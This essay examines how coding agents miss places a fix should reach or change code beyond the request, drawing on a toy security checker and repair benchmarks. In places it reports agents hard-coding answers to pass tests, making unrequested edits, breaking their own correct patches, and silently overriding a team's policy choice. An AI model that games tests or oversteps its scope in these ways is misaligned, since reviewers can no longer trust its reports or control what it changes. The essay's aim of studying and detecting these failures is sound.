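Changing a default is easy once the agent has the right line in front of it. In the larger version of the checker, though, the default has three copies. If different people wrote them, they might look like this:

```python
# Direct calls, such as load_profile()
def flagged(name):
    return name in UNTRUSTED

# Method calls, such as db.load_profile()
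def is_safe(call):
    return call.method not in UNTRUSTED

# Calls through a variable
def check(call, known_bad):
    if call.target in known_bad:
        warn(call)
```

An agent that fixes `flagged` and then searches for the same expression, `name in UNTRUSTED`, finds no other copy. A search for `UNTRUSTED` alone finds the second copy, in `is_safe`, along with any lines that load, print or document the table, which should stay as they are. It may also find the line that passes the table to `check`. The third copy is inside `check`, where the table has a different name, so the agent will see it only if it reads that function.

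To cover every site, the agent therefore has to work out what makes two pieces of code instances of the same pattern. Here, both let unlisted names through. The agent then has to find instances that share no text with the one it was shown. With little help from the code, it also has to decide when to stop looking. When a programmer renames a function in a compiled language, the compiler reports every call that still uses the old name. But a branch with the old default runs without an error, and a test of `load_profile()` passes as soon as `flagged` is right.

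An agent that rarely misses any given place will often miss at least one when there are many. If it has a 90% chance of finding each place, independently of the others, it finds all of three places 73% of the time but all of sixteen only 19% of the time. In real searches the chances aren't independent, since a good query can find a dozen copies at once and a wrong assumption can make the agent miss them all. The number of places still matters when interpreting the experiments, because most of them score an agent on whether it found every place, not on the share it found.

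### Repairs spread over several places

Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested four coding agents on 404 bugs whose official repair changes at least two separate blocks of code. Of these, 372 came from Java projects and 32 from Python. Each agent received the bug report and the commands for building and testing the project, and attempted each bug once. A bug counted as repaired if the patch passed all the available tests.

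The table combines the study's five categories of spread into two. Its last column gives the share of bugs for which the agent edited every file the developers edited.

| Agent and model | Repaired, official fix in one file (266 bugs) | Repaired, official fix in several files (138 bugs) | Edited all the developers' files (404 bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 89.1% | 66.1% |
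| Codex, GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.1% | 75.2% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.6% | 30.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 30.5% | 20.3% | 40.3% |

The two weaker agents did much worse on bugs whose repair spanned several files. Claude Code did a few points worse on those bugs, and Codex did slightly better. Nashid and colleagues write that accuracy consistently declines as repairs become more dispersed, but for the two stronger agents that trend depends heavily on the most dispersed category, which has only 15 bugs.

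The high repair rates don't mean that the stronger agents would find every copy of a default. While working on each Java bug, agents could run the tests that exposed it. If each missed place makes some test fail, the agent can use the failures to find the remaining places. A user who reports one missed call to `load_profile()` usually has no failing tests for the other branches, so the agent has to find those branches on its own.

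Claude Code repaired 375 bugs but edited every file in the developers' fix for only 267, so at least 108 of its successful patches left one or more of those files unchanged. Some were valid alternatives. For one bug in a text-encoding library, the developers moved a comparison that could crash on missing values into a shared helper, changing three files. Claude Code added a check in the file where the crash occurred, and every test passed. Other patches may have missed places that no test exercises. Nashid and colleagues say it remains unclear how many patches that leave out some of the developers' files are equivalent to the developers' fixes and how many only satisfy the tests.

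#### Three repairs that stopped short

All four agents failed to fix the same twelve bugs. One of these, in the Java library Jackson, is close to the checker's problem because its repair repeats similar changes. The full repair makes 26 edits in 16 files, and part of it replaces `e.getMessage()` with a call to a shared function that words the error message. Claude Code changed three of the 16 files. Codex changed four files, two of them wrong. Gemini CLI made 51 edits in a single file, and Qwen Code used its tools 86 times without producing a valid patch.

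An agent can at least search for the old expression, although it would still have to judge which uses of such a common method call needed changing. Nashid and colleagues conclude that the agents focused on the local code and didn't apply the edit to similar code elsewhere.

Three of the four agents made the same incomplete fix to a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The function had to handle both text and raw bytes, which Python treats as different types even when they spell the same word. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI only converted bytes to text at the start of the function, while the official fix also updated the comparisons inside the code. The agents' patches failed the original test and broke other tests.

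All three had edited both files that needed changing, so they count as having found everything on the study's file-level measure. The code they missed was further down in files they had already opened. Converting input once, on entry, is often good practice, which may be why three different models chose it. But it works only if all the later code expects the converted form, and checking that takes a second search through the function.

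The third case is in Closure, Google's JavaScript compiler, where the repair spans three files. Claude Code and Codex each changed two of them. Claude Code made all 12 failing tests pass and Codex made ten pass. But code in the third file still expected the old data representation, so each agent's changes caused two new failures in the tests of that code. In this case the test failures did show where a change was missing, but neither agent made it.

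#### Whether unlike places are harder to find

Nashid and colleagues also measured how much the edits in each official repair differ from one another. Their score, hunk divergence, is

Div(P) = ln(n) × (average difference between pairs of edits)

where n is the number of edits and the difference covers wording, syntax and whether the edits are in the same file. For every agent, the bugs it failed to repair had higher scores than those it repaired. Claude Code's medians were 0.47 and 0.40.

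This could mean that agents overlook places that don't resemble the one they started from. But the ln(n) factor also raises the score when there are more edits. The Jackson bug has the highest score in the set, 1.599. With 26 edits, ln(n) is 3.26, so the average difference between its edits is about 0.49. Another unrepaired bug scores only 0.363, but it has just two edits, and they differ by about 0.52. The Jackson bug scores higher because it has more edits, although they are no more varied.

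Better search tools helped one of the weaker agents. On 82 of the bugs, the researchers gave Gemini CLI and Qwen Code commands for looking up classes and methods anywhere in the repository. Gemini CLI then repaired 47 bugs, up from 39, and edited every file the developers had changed on 48, up from 42. Qwen Code's repairs rose only from 24 to 26. Lookup commands are of limited use to an agent that doesn't know where to look. On one bug, Gemini CLI looked up the class that needed a new method, while Qwen Code looked up a different class and submitted nothing.

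### Stopping after the main place

In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 attempt 100 issues three times each. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of tasks from Python projects. Of the 900 attempts, 243 failed the held-out tests. Three researchers compared the failed patches with the official ones, read the agents' logs, and assigned each failure one main cause.

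One issue was a request for a new error-code option on all of Django's database constraints, which are rules such as "no two rows may share this value". The models added the option to the base class and to the constraints defined in the same part of the codebase. They consistently missed `ExclusionConstraint`, which is in a separate directory for the PostgreSQL database, so their patches worked with Django's default database settings but broke for PostgreSQL users.

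This case is similar to the checker's third branch, but it comes from a real project and should have been easier to find. `ExclusionConstraint` inherits from a class the models had already edited, so searching the whole repository for subclasses would have found it. Jiang and colleagues say that agents often stop exploring once they find a plausible base class.

They attribute 17 of the 243 failures (7%) to missed locations or edits to the wrong layer of the program, and conclude that finding the code is no longer a main obstacle. They qualify this conclusion by noting that the models find the primary location well but struggle when a fix crosses files or layers.

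A larger group of failures were partial fixes, where the agent edited the right code but handled only some of the required behavior. Jiang and colleagues' counts for each model imply 46 to 58 partial fixes in total, or 19% to 24% of the failures. GPT-5 had the most, with 21.

Partial fixes and missed places can overlap. In one issue, Astropy needed to write tables with custom header rows. Claude changed the code that writes the tables but not the code that reads them back, which still treated the extra header rows as data and crashed. Jiang and colleagues class this as a partial fix, but it could equally count as a missed place because the reading code needed a matching change.

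The two groups together account for 63 to 75 failures, or 7% to 8% of all 900 attempts. That count includes some patches that missed inputs rather than places. It also leaves out any patches that missed a place no test covered, because the study covered only patches that failed. For example, a patch that skipped `ExclusionConstraint` would have passed if the tests had used only the default database.

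#### Nine bugs in Kubernetes

The CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, published an engineer's smaller comparison on that system. Kubernetes runs software across many machines and has several million lines of code. In April 2026, the engineer gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the issue descriptions for nine bugs that contributors were then fixing. The agent worked in three set-ups: one with only the excerpts returned by a search index, one with a full copy of the code and ordinary search commands, and one with both. Each session was limited to five minutes, and the engineer graded each patch against the contributors' own.

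One bug put container statuses in the wrong order when a machine's clock moved backwards. Two separate pieces of code sorted the statuses, and the agent that saw only excerpts fixed just one of them. The write-up doesn't report this omission for the other two set-ups, which could read whole files.

More access didn't help on a bug in the Windows networking code. In all three set-ups, the agent fixed the core problem but missed changes in a second file and in the code connecting the two. On a storage bug, the agent in the two set-ups with a full copy of the code found a partial fix already in the codebase, stopped there, and missed another change needed to fix the bug. One of those sessions used its full five minutes, so the time limit may have contributed.

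The engineer concludes that agents mainly struggle to discover how far a change has to reach, because they stop once the immediate issue appears resolved. This conclusion fits the Django case, but it rests on nine bugs, one grader and, apparently, one run per set-up, so it is weak evidence of how often agents stop too early. The write-up also suggests that detailed issues avoid the problem, since the agent scored well in every set-up when the issue named the file, the function and the expected behavior.

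### Finding the places and writing the repair

An agent can find every place that needs changing and still fail because it doesn't know what to write there. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how Linux kernel bugs are found and fixed, includes an experiment that separates finding the places from knowing what to write. The researchers ran 13 repair methods on 80 crashes reported by syzbot, Google's automated bug-finding system. The methods ranged from a single prompt to agents based on Claude Fable 5 and Codex 5.6, which are much newer than the models in the Java study. Two language models judged whether each patch fixed the same root cause as the official one, and the researchers settled disagreements.

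| Method | Edited at least one correct file | Edited exactly the correct files | Edited exactly the correct functions | Fixed (of 80) | Partly fixed (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 agent | 62% | 45% | 15% | 3 | 19 |
| Codex 5.6 agent | 64% | 46% | 16% | 4 | 17 |
| CrashFixer, an agent built for the kernel | 61% | 45% | 14% | 5 | 20 |
| Told which files to change | 100% | 95% | 21% | 0 | 10 |
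| Told which files and functions to change | 95% | 80% | 64% | 2 | 4 |

The official fix spanned several files for 18 of the bugs and several functions for 31. Without being told where to edit, no method found all the files for any of the 18 or all the functions for any of the 31. Bai and colleagues report that the methods missed places that needed editing rather than editing irrelevant ones. All the exact file matches therefore came from the 62 bugs with a single file to find. The Fable 5 agent matched the file exactly for about 36 of those, or 58%.

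Methods given the complete list of files, or of both files and functions, still fixed no more than two bugs. Kernel code depends on conventions that nobody has written down in a checkable form, such as the order in which code must take locks, so a patch can change the right place and still be wrong because it breaks one. For bugs like these, a list of sites would improve site coverage without producing many more working fixes. For the checker, by contrast, the edit takes one line and most of the work is finding the copies.

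These results are far below the 89% that Claude Code and Codex achieved on multi-file bugs in the Java and Python study, but the kernel methods worked under much harder conditions. They couldn't compile their patches or rerun the crash, whereas the agents on the Java bugs could test as they went. Bai and colleagues also chose only bugs whose first official fix had needed revision. The comparison suggests that feedback from tests greatly helps agents complete a repair, although the studies differ in too many other ways to measure the effect.

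### Missed places and the next bug

The tests for one issue may miss an incomplete fix that becomes apparent only when somebody works on the next issue. *CHAINSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) looked for such fixes by giving agents 100 sequences of related bugs from 54 Python projects. Each sequence comes from a single repository, and nearly all have three bugs. In one condition, the agent starts each bug with the official fixes for the earlier ones in place. In another, it builds on its own earlier patches.

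In a sequence from MONAI, a library for medical imaging, the official fix for an earlier bug changed five files. The agent edited the two that the issue named and left out supporting changes in the other three. On a later bug, it edited the target file correctly, but a test still failed because those supporting changes were missing.

Agents solved 58.9% of bugs when they started from official fixes for earlier bugs and 36.5% when they started from their own fixes, averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the agent's context. They solved the first bug in a sequence about equally often either way. GPT-5.5 solved the third bug 75.9% of the time when it started from official fixes and 28.2% of the time when it started from its own. Letting agents keep their conversation from one bug to the next barely changed the average, though it helped GPT-5.5 somewhat.

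Jin and colleagues then examined 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 318 of them (48%), the same model had solved the bug when it started from official fixes, so they attribute these failures to the agent's own earlier patches. Where they could trace the problem to a single file, the earlier patch had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much.

That ratio is the best evidence here that leaving places out is the more common error, but it probably overstates how often agents write narrow fixes. Agents failed outright on more than 40% of first bugs, and an unfixed earlier bug also leaves needed changes missing. Some of the 318 failures may also be due to chance, since an agent can fix a bug in one run and fail to fix it in the next.

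The official patch may include changes that go beyond the bug described in the earlier issue, so an agent that leaves some of them out may still have fixed that bug. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that later tests sometimes rely on changes that nobody could have inferred from the earlier description. In the MONAI case, the three missing changes were supporting refactors, and an agent that fixed only what the issue described might have done exactly what that user wanted.

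### How often people miss places

Programmers also miss places, sometimes nearly all of them. The developers of the Roslyn compiler covered under 4% of the sites where a pattern occurred, even though it had the same recognisable form throughout. That case is memorable because they missed so many sites, and like Stone's review of zero-days, it doesn't give a typical rate.

Bai and colleagues surveyed a broader sample of 6,946 fixed syzbot kernel bugs and found that at least 4.1% of the fixes repaired an earlier fix in the same collection. The true share is probably higher, because their count leaves out follow-ups to fixes outside the collection.

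It doesn't measure how often fixes miss places, however. In the survey's own example, an earlier fix made some networking code hold on to an object that certain sockets don't have, and the follow-up limited the change to sockets that have one. The first fix was too broad, but it hadn't missed a second location. Bai and colleagues also describe a study by Liu and colleagues of incomplete kernel fixes, which found three recurring causes: developers followed the surface symptom, neglected similar modules, or introduced a new error. Only neglecting similar modules is clearly a failure to find every place that needed the fix.

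People also seem to take longer to fix a bug when the fix is far from the crash. About 10% of the syzbot fixes were outside the directory where the crash occurred, and 4.2% were in a different subsystem. Bai and colleagues report a median of 55 days to fix these bugs, compared with 33 for the rest. They may have been harder for other reasons too, but a crash that points to the wrong part of the code gives people and agents the same poor starting point.

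### Why the agent and human figures don't line up

The 7% to 8% of attempts that Jiang and colleagues found incomplete are not directly comparable with the kernel's 4.1%. The agents' patches were unreviewed first attempts, and held-out tests caught the omissions immediately. The kernel patches had passed review, and their faults became known only when somebody later fixed them. The projects, languages and definitions of an incomplete fix also differ.

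The agent experiments can't show how often humans find every place a pattern occurs, because they use the human patch as the answer key. A developer who changed five files scores five out of five, even if a sixth needed changing. An agent that finds the sixth gets no credit for it, and loses credit on a measure that requires an exact match. The agent is also compared with a finished patch rather than a developer's first attempt. The Kubernetes engineer notes that pull requests reflect rounds of discussion, and the 80 kernel bugs are ones where the first human fix wasn't good enough either.

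A fair comparison would give people and agents the same bug report, the same tests and a similar amount of time, then score both against a list of places that neither had written. Researchers could get something closer to the kernel figure from records of everyday use, by counting how many merged agent patches needed a later fix and doing the same for patches by people in the same projects. They would have to read the later fixes to separate missed places from new mistakes. They would also need the review history, because when a reviewer catches a missed place before the merge, there is no later fix to count.

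## Fixes that reach too far, and when an agent should ask

An agent that looks hard for missed places can also change code it should have left alone. Jin and colleagues found this error much less often than missed places, but a test built from the user's example catches it no better. Patch D, which flags every call, passes the test for `load_profile`, as patch C does.

Suppose 400 calls in a project return results that reach a query. Forty of them are calls to unknown or untrusted functions, and ten of those forty are real vulnerabilities. Patch C warns about only those forty calls, while patch D warns about all 400. A developer with time to check 40 warnings a week would find all ten vulnerabilities in the first week with patch C, but only about one a week with patch D. If the team switches the checker off because of the false warnings, it also loses the warnings about `input` and `read_request`,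 which worked before the patch.

### Three kinds of over-broad fix

Patch D goes wrong because its rule is wider than the user intended. A test that `escape` still passes would expose it.

An agent can also apply the right rule in code the user didn't give it permission to edit. Suppose the payments team keeps its own copy of the checker in the same repository, and the agent applies patch C there too. Every call now gets the answer the user's rule requires, so tests of that rule will pass. But the payments team now has a stricter policy that nobody on the team agreed to.

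Unrelated changes are a separate problem. While changing the default, the agent might also merge the two tables into a class, rename `flagged` and add logging. If it does this carefully, the checker still treats every call as it would under patch C, so the fix is over-broad only in a loose sense. But the reviewer has to read sixty changed lines to find the one that changes the default.

### Anthropic's advice on doing too much

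Most of Anthropic's published advice concerns unrelated additions. Its overview for current models says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, add needless abstractions and build in flexibility that nobody requested. Anthropic offers customers an instruction that limits the model to changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary", and adds that a bug fix doesn't need cleanup of the surrounding code. It gives similar advice for Fable 5, which does unrequested tidying at higher effort settings. Higher effort may therefore help an agent find all three branches of the checker but also make it more likely to reorganise them.

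Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* has the most specific remedy. When a user asks for an open-ended feature, the model may also commit more test files than the change warrants. The suggested instruction tells it to report as follow-ups any existing bugs and behavior the task doesn't mention, unless the requested change depends on addressing them. Anthropic says this substantially reduced unrequested additions, with no measurable change in task success, but gives no figures.

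That result may not carry over to a bug report with a single example. If the user complains only about `load_profile`, the missing warning for `load_orders` is an existing bug that the task doesn't mention, so an agent that obeys the instruction would write patch A and list `load_orders` as a follow-up. The instruction also requires the agent to implement everything the task asks for, so a user who states the general rule should still get patch C.

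### Agents asked to fix code that already works

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) measured unnecessary edits directly by asking agents to fix bugs that had already been fixed. Its benchmark, FixedBench, consists of 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with the official fix applied to each before the agent started. The right response was to leave the code alone, though agents could edit tests, comments and documentation without penalty. In the main experiment, they could also see the fix in the project's history. Even so, the five models made unnecessary code changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

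The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue text only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the codebase to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is absent, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

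Telling Sonnet to reproduce the bug before fixing it didn't reliably prevent unnecessary edits. It recognised in 79.5% of runs that the bug was already gone, but left the code alone in only 65.5%. When the prompt also allowed it to stop, those figures were 81.0% and 80.5%. More thinking made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini's rate rose from 61.5% at low effort to 65.8% at the highest, but the main comparison gives 60.5% at that same highest setting, so the rise could easily be noise.

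With only the issue text, Sonnet edited the code in 70 of the 200 cases. A model used to review the logs labeled 61 of those runs (87.1%) as fixing a similar issue instead of the reported one, but only about 80% of its labels matched human ones in a check of 50 runs. Gloaguen and colleagues also counted every code change as a failure without checking whether the similar issue was a real bug. Their result shows that Sonnet often widened a request without being asked, but not how often the extra change did harm.

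Telling an agent that it may stop can make it more likely to leave an incomplete fix as it is. On 150 issues, the researchers first applied a faulty patch from a weaker model, so the code still needed work. Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these cases, and in 81.3% when the prompt allowed it to stop. The same could happen with the checker if somebody had already applied patch A. An agent that reproduced the complaint about `load_profile` would see the correct warning and could conclude that the work was done, without checking the other four unknown calls.

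#### Newer models and the effect of training on tests

Later models still edit correct code. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix 1,512 programs that had no bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol left 48.0% of them unchanged and broke 9.3%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro left 31.0% unchanged and broke 13.4%. Asking for a fix implies that the code is broken, so the models would probably edit and break fewer programs if given a neutral prompt. The models also made unnecessary changes to programs that did have a bug. GPT-5.6 Sol changed an average of 4.1 lines to repair one-line faults, and only 61.5% of its edits were necessary.

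Zhan and colleagues also trained three models with a reward for passing tests and compared each model before and after training. The smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, went from solving 36.5% of the buggy programs to 55.1%, but the share of correct programs it left alone fell from 30.6% to 19.3%. The two larger models also solved more of the buggy programs and left fewer correct programs alone, with drops of about six points for one and four for the other. A test that only passes or fails doesn't penalize extra lines, and these results are direct evidence that training on tests can encourage unnecessary edits, though they don't measure narrow fixes.

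Zhan and colleagues say that this training also teaches models to edit more, but their results on new bugs support that less clearly. The average number of changed lines fell slightly for the two smaller models and rose only for the largest, from 7.4 to 7.9. But the share of necessary edits fell for all three.

When the researchers added a reward for making only necessary edits, the average repair shrank to about three lines and the models left 46% to 52% of correct programs unchanged. Their method decides which lines are necessary by comparing them with a reference repair. If the reference for the checker changed only the branch for direct calls, the reward would count edits to the other two branches as unnecessary.

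Agents can also do damage by continuing to work after they have a correct patch. *Termination Lag* (2026) reports that in successful runs, between a third and more than half of an agent's steps come after its first correct patch. In 3% to 31% of runs, depending on the benchmark and model, the agent broke that patch and later fixed it.

### Doing what the user named or what the user wanted

These results are evidence against needless edits, which hardly anyone defends. It is harder to decide whether an agent that is told about `load_profile` should also change how the other four unknown calls are handled.

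One position is that the agent should do only what the user named. Every changed line needs review, so a larger edit takes more work to check, even when the bug is small. Zhan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Watanabe and colleagues in which people revised 45% of coding agents' merged pull requests. In the checker, patches A and C each change about one line, but C takes longer to review because it affects every unlisted function, including ones not yet written. Somebody may have chosen the permissive default to keep false alarms down, in which case an agent that changes it without saying so overrules that decision on the user's behalf.

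The other position holds that the evident purpose is part of the request, so a patch that handles only the example is incomplete. Users usually report the case they happened to run into, which may not be special. If the agent repairs only that case, the user has to find and report each of the others. Patch A also gives false reassurance, because the reported call now produces a warning and the user has no reason to suspect that `fetch_token` doesn't.

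Whether an agent should extend a fix depends largely on which mistake the user would notice and could undo. A user may not realize that a checker has missed a call, but would notice if it flagged too many, and a developer can reverse patch C in a minute. That favors extending the rule. But if the user reported that a cleanup script had failed to delete one old account, extending that request to every inactive account could destroy data before anyone noticed that the agent had read it so broadly.

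#### Three requests

Suppose the user writes, "Treat unknown function calls as untrusted." Both positions lead to patch C, because the user has named the whole class and made the policy decision. An agent that returns patch A has done less than the user asked. The instruction also covers the method-call branch, since a method call is a function call. The agent still has to decide whether "unknown" means absent from the tables or lacking source code, but it doesn't have to decide how far to go beyond the request.

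A lone bug report, such as "`load_profile()` reaches a query and I get no warning", is much less clear. It doesn't ask for a change, and Anthropic's suggested instruction for Fable 5 would have the agent report its findings and wait whenever the user is only describing a problem. Many users would find that irritating in a bug tracker, where a report normally means "please fix this". Even if the user wants a fix, they may distrust unlisted functions, anything that reads stored data, or only this function. The purpose is too unclear to justify changing the default without telling anyone, so patch A with a clear note about the other calls is the better response.

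If the user writes, "Some calls get past the checker, for instance `load_profile()`", patch A fails on either view. "For instance" means there are other cases, so even an agent that does only what the words cover has to fix more than `load_profile()`. But the phrase doesn't identify the other cases, so the agent should look in the code for where the fix should stop, state the rule it has inferred, or ask.

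### Whether agents ask, and whether answers help

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that agents seldom asked questions unless the prompt told them to. The study used a model to shorten 500 GitHub issues so that important details were missing. A second model played the user and answered questions using only the full issue and a list of the files to change. When the prompt required the agents to ask questions, they resolved up to 74% more issues than when they worked from the shortened version alone. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

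Knowing when to ask was harder. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.5 could reliably tell vague issues from complete ones, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. All the models tested are now old. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also shortened the issues mostly by removing code snippets and error messages, whereas a user who reports `load_profile` in the checker request gives a concrete example but leaves out the rule. An agent could notice a missing error message and still not notice that one example fits several rules.

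Newer models also do much better when their questions are answered. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 projects built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork. The agent received an incomplete request and instructions to clarify it. It questioned a simulated client, then wrote the software without further help. The table shows how often two models delivered software that passed every test.

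| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no questions | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request, questions allowed | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

These gains are probably much larger than a user would see on an ordinary bug fix. The initial requests omitted details such as how to start the program and what output it should produce, so an agent that didn't ask could write good software and still fail.

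Li and colleagues also quizzed each agent on the requirements in a separate run. Depending on the model, agents still gave wrong answers about 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. For another 6% to 8% of all requirements, the agent explained the requirement correctly but its software failed the matching test. Asking the client more questions would probably not have prevented those failures.

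The user also has to be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which examined 700 underspecified software tasks, argues that a useful question must affect whether the task succeeds and fall within what the user knows. "Should every function missing from both tables count as untrusted?" meets both conditions. "Does `check` receive the same table as `is_safe`?" does not, because the user may never have opened those files and the agent can read them. Some models in *Ambig-SWE* wasted questions this way. Qwen3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, then searched the code for them even after getting an answer.

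### Listing the other cases, or asking first

An agent can write patch A, then tell the user that four other unlisted functions get through for the same reason and that changing the default would cover them. The user gets the repair immediately and can decide whether to change the default. This works well when somebody reads the summary, but in an automated pipeline where nobody does, the result is the same as patch A alone.

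Asking first makes sense when a wrong guess would cost more than the interruption. If *p* is the chance that the agent's preferred reading is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on it, and *q* the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

*p* × *L* > *q*

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent has misread the request, and answering a question would take the user ten minutes. In the toy checker, reversing the wrong patch takes five minutes, so the expected loss is 1.5 minutes and the agent should go ahead. In a large codebase, the same one-line change might raise hundreds of warnings and delay a release by three hours. The expected loss is then 54 minutes, so the agent should ask.

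Anthropic's suggested instruction for Opus 5 sets a similar threshold, telling the model to check in only when different readings would lead to "materially different work". If the agent judges that by the size of the edit, it will never ask about patches A and C. It should compare their effects instead, which is easy here because it can run both versions. It could then ask, "Your report covers one function. The same change for all unlisted functions adds 312 warnings. Do you want it?" Most users could answer that without opening the code.

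Agents that run unattended are less likely to ask. For long tasks, Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5.1 that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions. This keeps the model from stopping for needless approval, but Anthropic warns that it can also make the model ask less about ambiguous requests. A companion instruction has the model finish everything that doesn't depend on the answer and state the assumption it made. If a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless, the model should end its turn with the question. For the checker, the agent could add `load_profile` to the table overnight and leave the default for the user to decide in the morning.

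## Detecting a narrow fix

In the morning, the user finds a patch and a passing test for `load_profile`. Any of patches A to D would produce that result, so the user needs checks that only patch C would pass.

### Fresh cases from the intended class

The most direct check is to run the patched code on cases the agent never saw. Suppose the patch handles a share *c* of the intended class, and a tester draws *m* cases from the class at random, independently of one another. The chance that every case passes is

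P(all pass) = c^m

A patch that handles 60% of the class has a 0.6 probability of passing one extra case, about 0.08 of passing all five if there are five, and about 0.006 of passing all ten if there are ten. Testing with a single extra case would therefore miss the narrow fix more often than not, while testing with ten would almost certainly detect it.

The more of the class a patch handles, the more cases the tester needs. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs six cases if *c* is 0.6, 29 if it is 0.9, and 299 if it is 0.99. A few fresh cases will expose patch A, but they can easily miss the failure in a patch that overlooks one rare kind of call.

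The formula fails if the cases aren't independent, and in practice they often aren't. People who write extra tests tend to start from the reported case and change it slightly, which in this example produces `load_orders`, `load_settings` and `load_invoices`. Patch B passes every test of this kind, however many the tester adds, because they all depend on a single condition in the code.

Suppose the unknown functions fall into families by first word, and a patch handles every function in some families, which together contain 60% of the functions. If the tester picks one family at random, weighted by size, and draws ten names from it, all ten pass with probability 0.6 instead of 0.006. If the tester picks two families this way and draws five names from each, all ten pass with probability 0.36. The chance of a pass therefore depends on the number of families tested and hardly at all on the number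 of names drawn from each. If the tester uses only the family containing the given example, the chance of a pass is close to 1, because the agent wrote the patch to handle that example.

This helps to explain why held-out tests added little in EvilGenie but are central to SpecBench. EvilGenie held back a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, so the hidden cases came from the same pool as the visible ones. The visible cases had therefore already ruled out most of the programs that the hidden ones could catch. For example, if a problem has 23 visible cases and ten hidden ones, and every value of *c* was equally likely beforehand, a program that passes the visible cases by some partial method has a 24/34, or 71%, chance of passing the hidden ones too.

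Random held-out cases are better at catching hard-coding because a stored answer doesn't help with an input the agent never saw. No hard-coded solution to a fair EvilGenie problem passed every test. The honest attempts that failed hidden tests each failed only one, but there were only four such attempts.

In Zhao and colleagues' SpecBench, the hidden tests combine features that the visible tests check separately. A tester could make the checker's held-out cases differ from the visible test in a similar way. If the visible test is a direct call to a function whose name starts with `load_`, the held-out cases should include method calls and other names.

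Patch D passes all of these cases, so the tester also needs some from outside the class, such as `escape`.

### Altering the example and generating new ones

A tester who is unsure about the whole class can start with the given example and change one detail that shouldn't matter. If the warning disappears, the patch relied on that detail. For example, if the tester renames `load_profile` to `fetch_zebra` throughout the program, the data are still untrusted and the warning should remain, but it disappears under patches A and B. If the tester keeps the original name but writes the call as `db.load_profile()`, the warning disappears under a version of patch C that covers only direct calls.

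The tester has to choose the alteration carefully. Renaming the function to `load_zebra` wouldn't expose patch B, and renaming it to `escape` should turn the warning off.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Seaborn, a Python charting library. An issue asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its inputs, `x` and `y`. The project's test had missing values in both. A patch from an IBM agent removed the missing values from each input separately, then raised an error if the two were left with different lengths. It passed the project's test but failed when only `x` had missing values. The patch also appears to pair the wrong points if `x` and `y` each lack one value in different rows, which would give a wrong curve without raising an error.

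Property-based testing automates the search for such cases. The tester states a rule, and a program generates many inputs and checks the rule on each:

```python
names = random_names(1000) + list(TRUSTED) + list(UNTRUSTED)
for name in names:
    assert flagged(name) == (name not in TRUSTED)
```

Patches A and B fail almost at once. The listed names are there to catch patch D, because a random six-letter string matches `escape` only about once in 309 million tries. This method depends on somebody stating the rule correctly. The assertion above is nearly identical to the code in patch C, so if the tester and the agent both misread "unknown" in the same way, the test will pass anyway.

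A tester can write a metamorphic test without knowing the right answer for any input, as long as they know how the answers to related inputs should compare. For example, the checker should treat a function the same way whether the program calls it directly, as a method or through a variable. Patch C fails this test if the agent applied it in only one branch.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. The original checker passes the consistency check because it lets unknown calls through in all three forms, and patch D also passes if it flags everything in every branch. A different relation exposes D, because adding a function to the trusted table should stop the warnings about that function, but under D they continue.

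### Searching the code and the diff

A static query searches code for a pattern without running the code. Here the tester could search for every place that checks the table of untrusted names and treats everything else as safe. In the original code, this query should match all three branches. If the agent applies patch C to one of them, two matches remain. After patch A, all three remain because A doesn't change the default.

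The tester should first run the query on the old code to confirm that it finds the place the user complained about. The query may still miss the third branch, where the table has a different name, unless the search tool can follow the table from one function into another.

Scanning the diff for text copied from the example takes less work. A script collects the names, numbers and strings in the user's report and searches for them in the added lines. It finds `load_profile` in patch A. It would find patch B only if it also searched for fragments such as `load_`, which would cause more false alarms. The scan should skip test files, since a good regression test for this bug will contain `load_profile`. It also misses narrow patches that copy nothing from the report, such as the one for Seaborn.

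The table shows these checks applied to the checker with three branches. Patches A, B and D are in place in every branch, and the query can follow the renamed table. The complete patch C passes every check.

| Check | A | B | C in one branch | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls to three more `load_` functions | Exposed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Direct calls to `fetch_token`, `decode_blob` and `send_report` | Exposed | Exposed | Missed | Missed |
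| `load_profile` renamed `fetch_zebra`, called directly | Exposed | Exposed | Missed | Missed |
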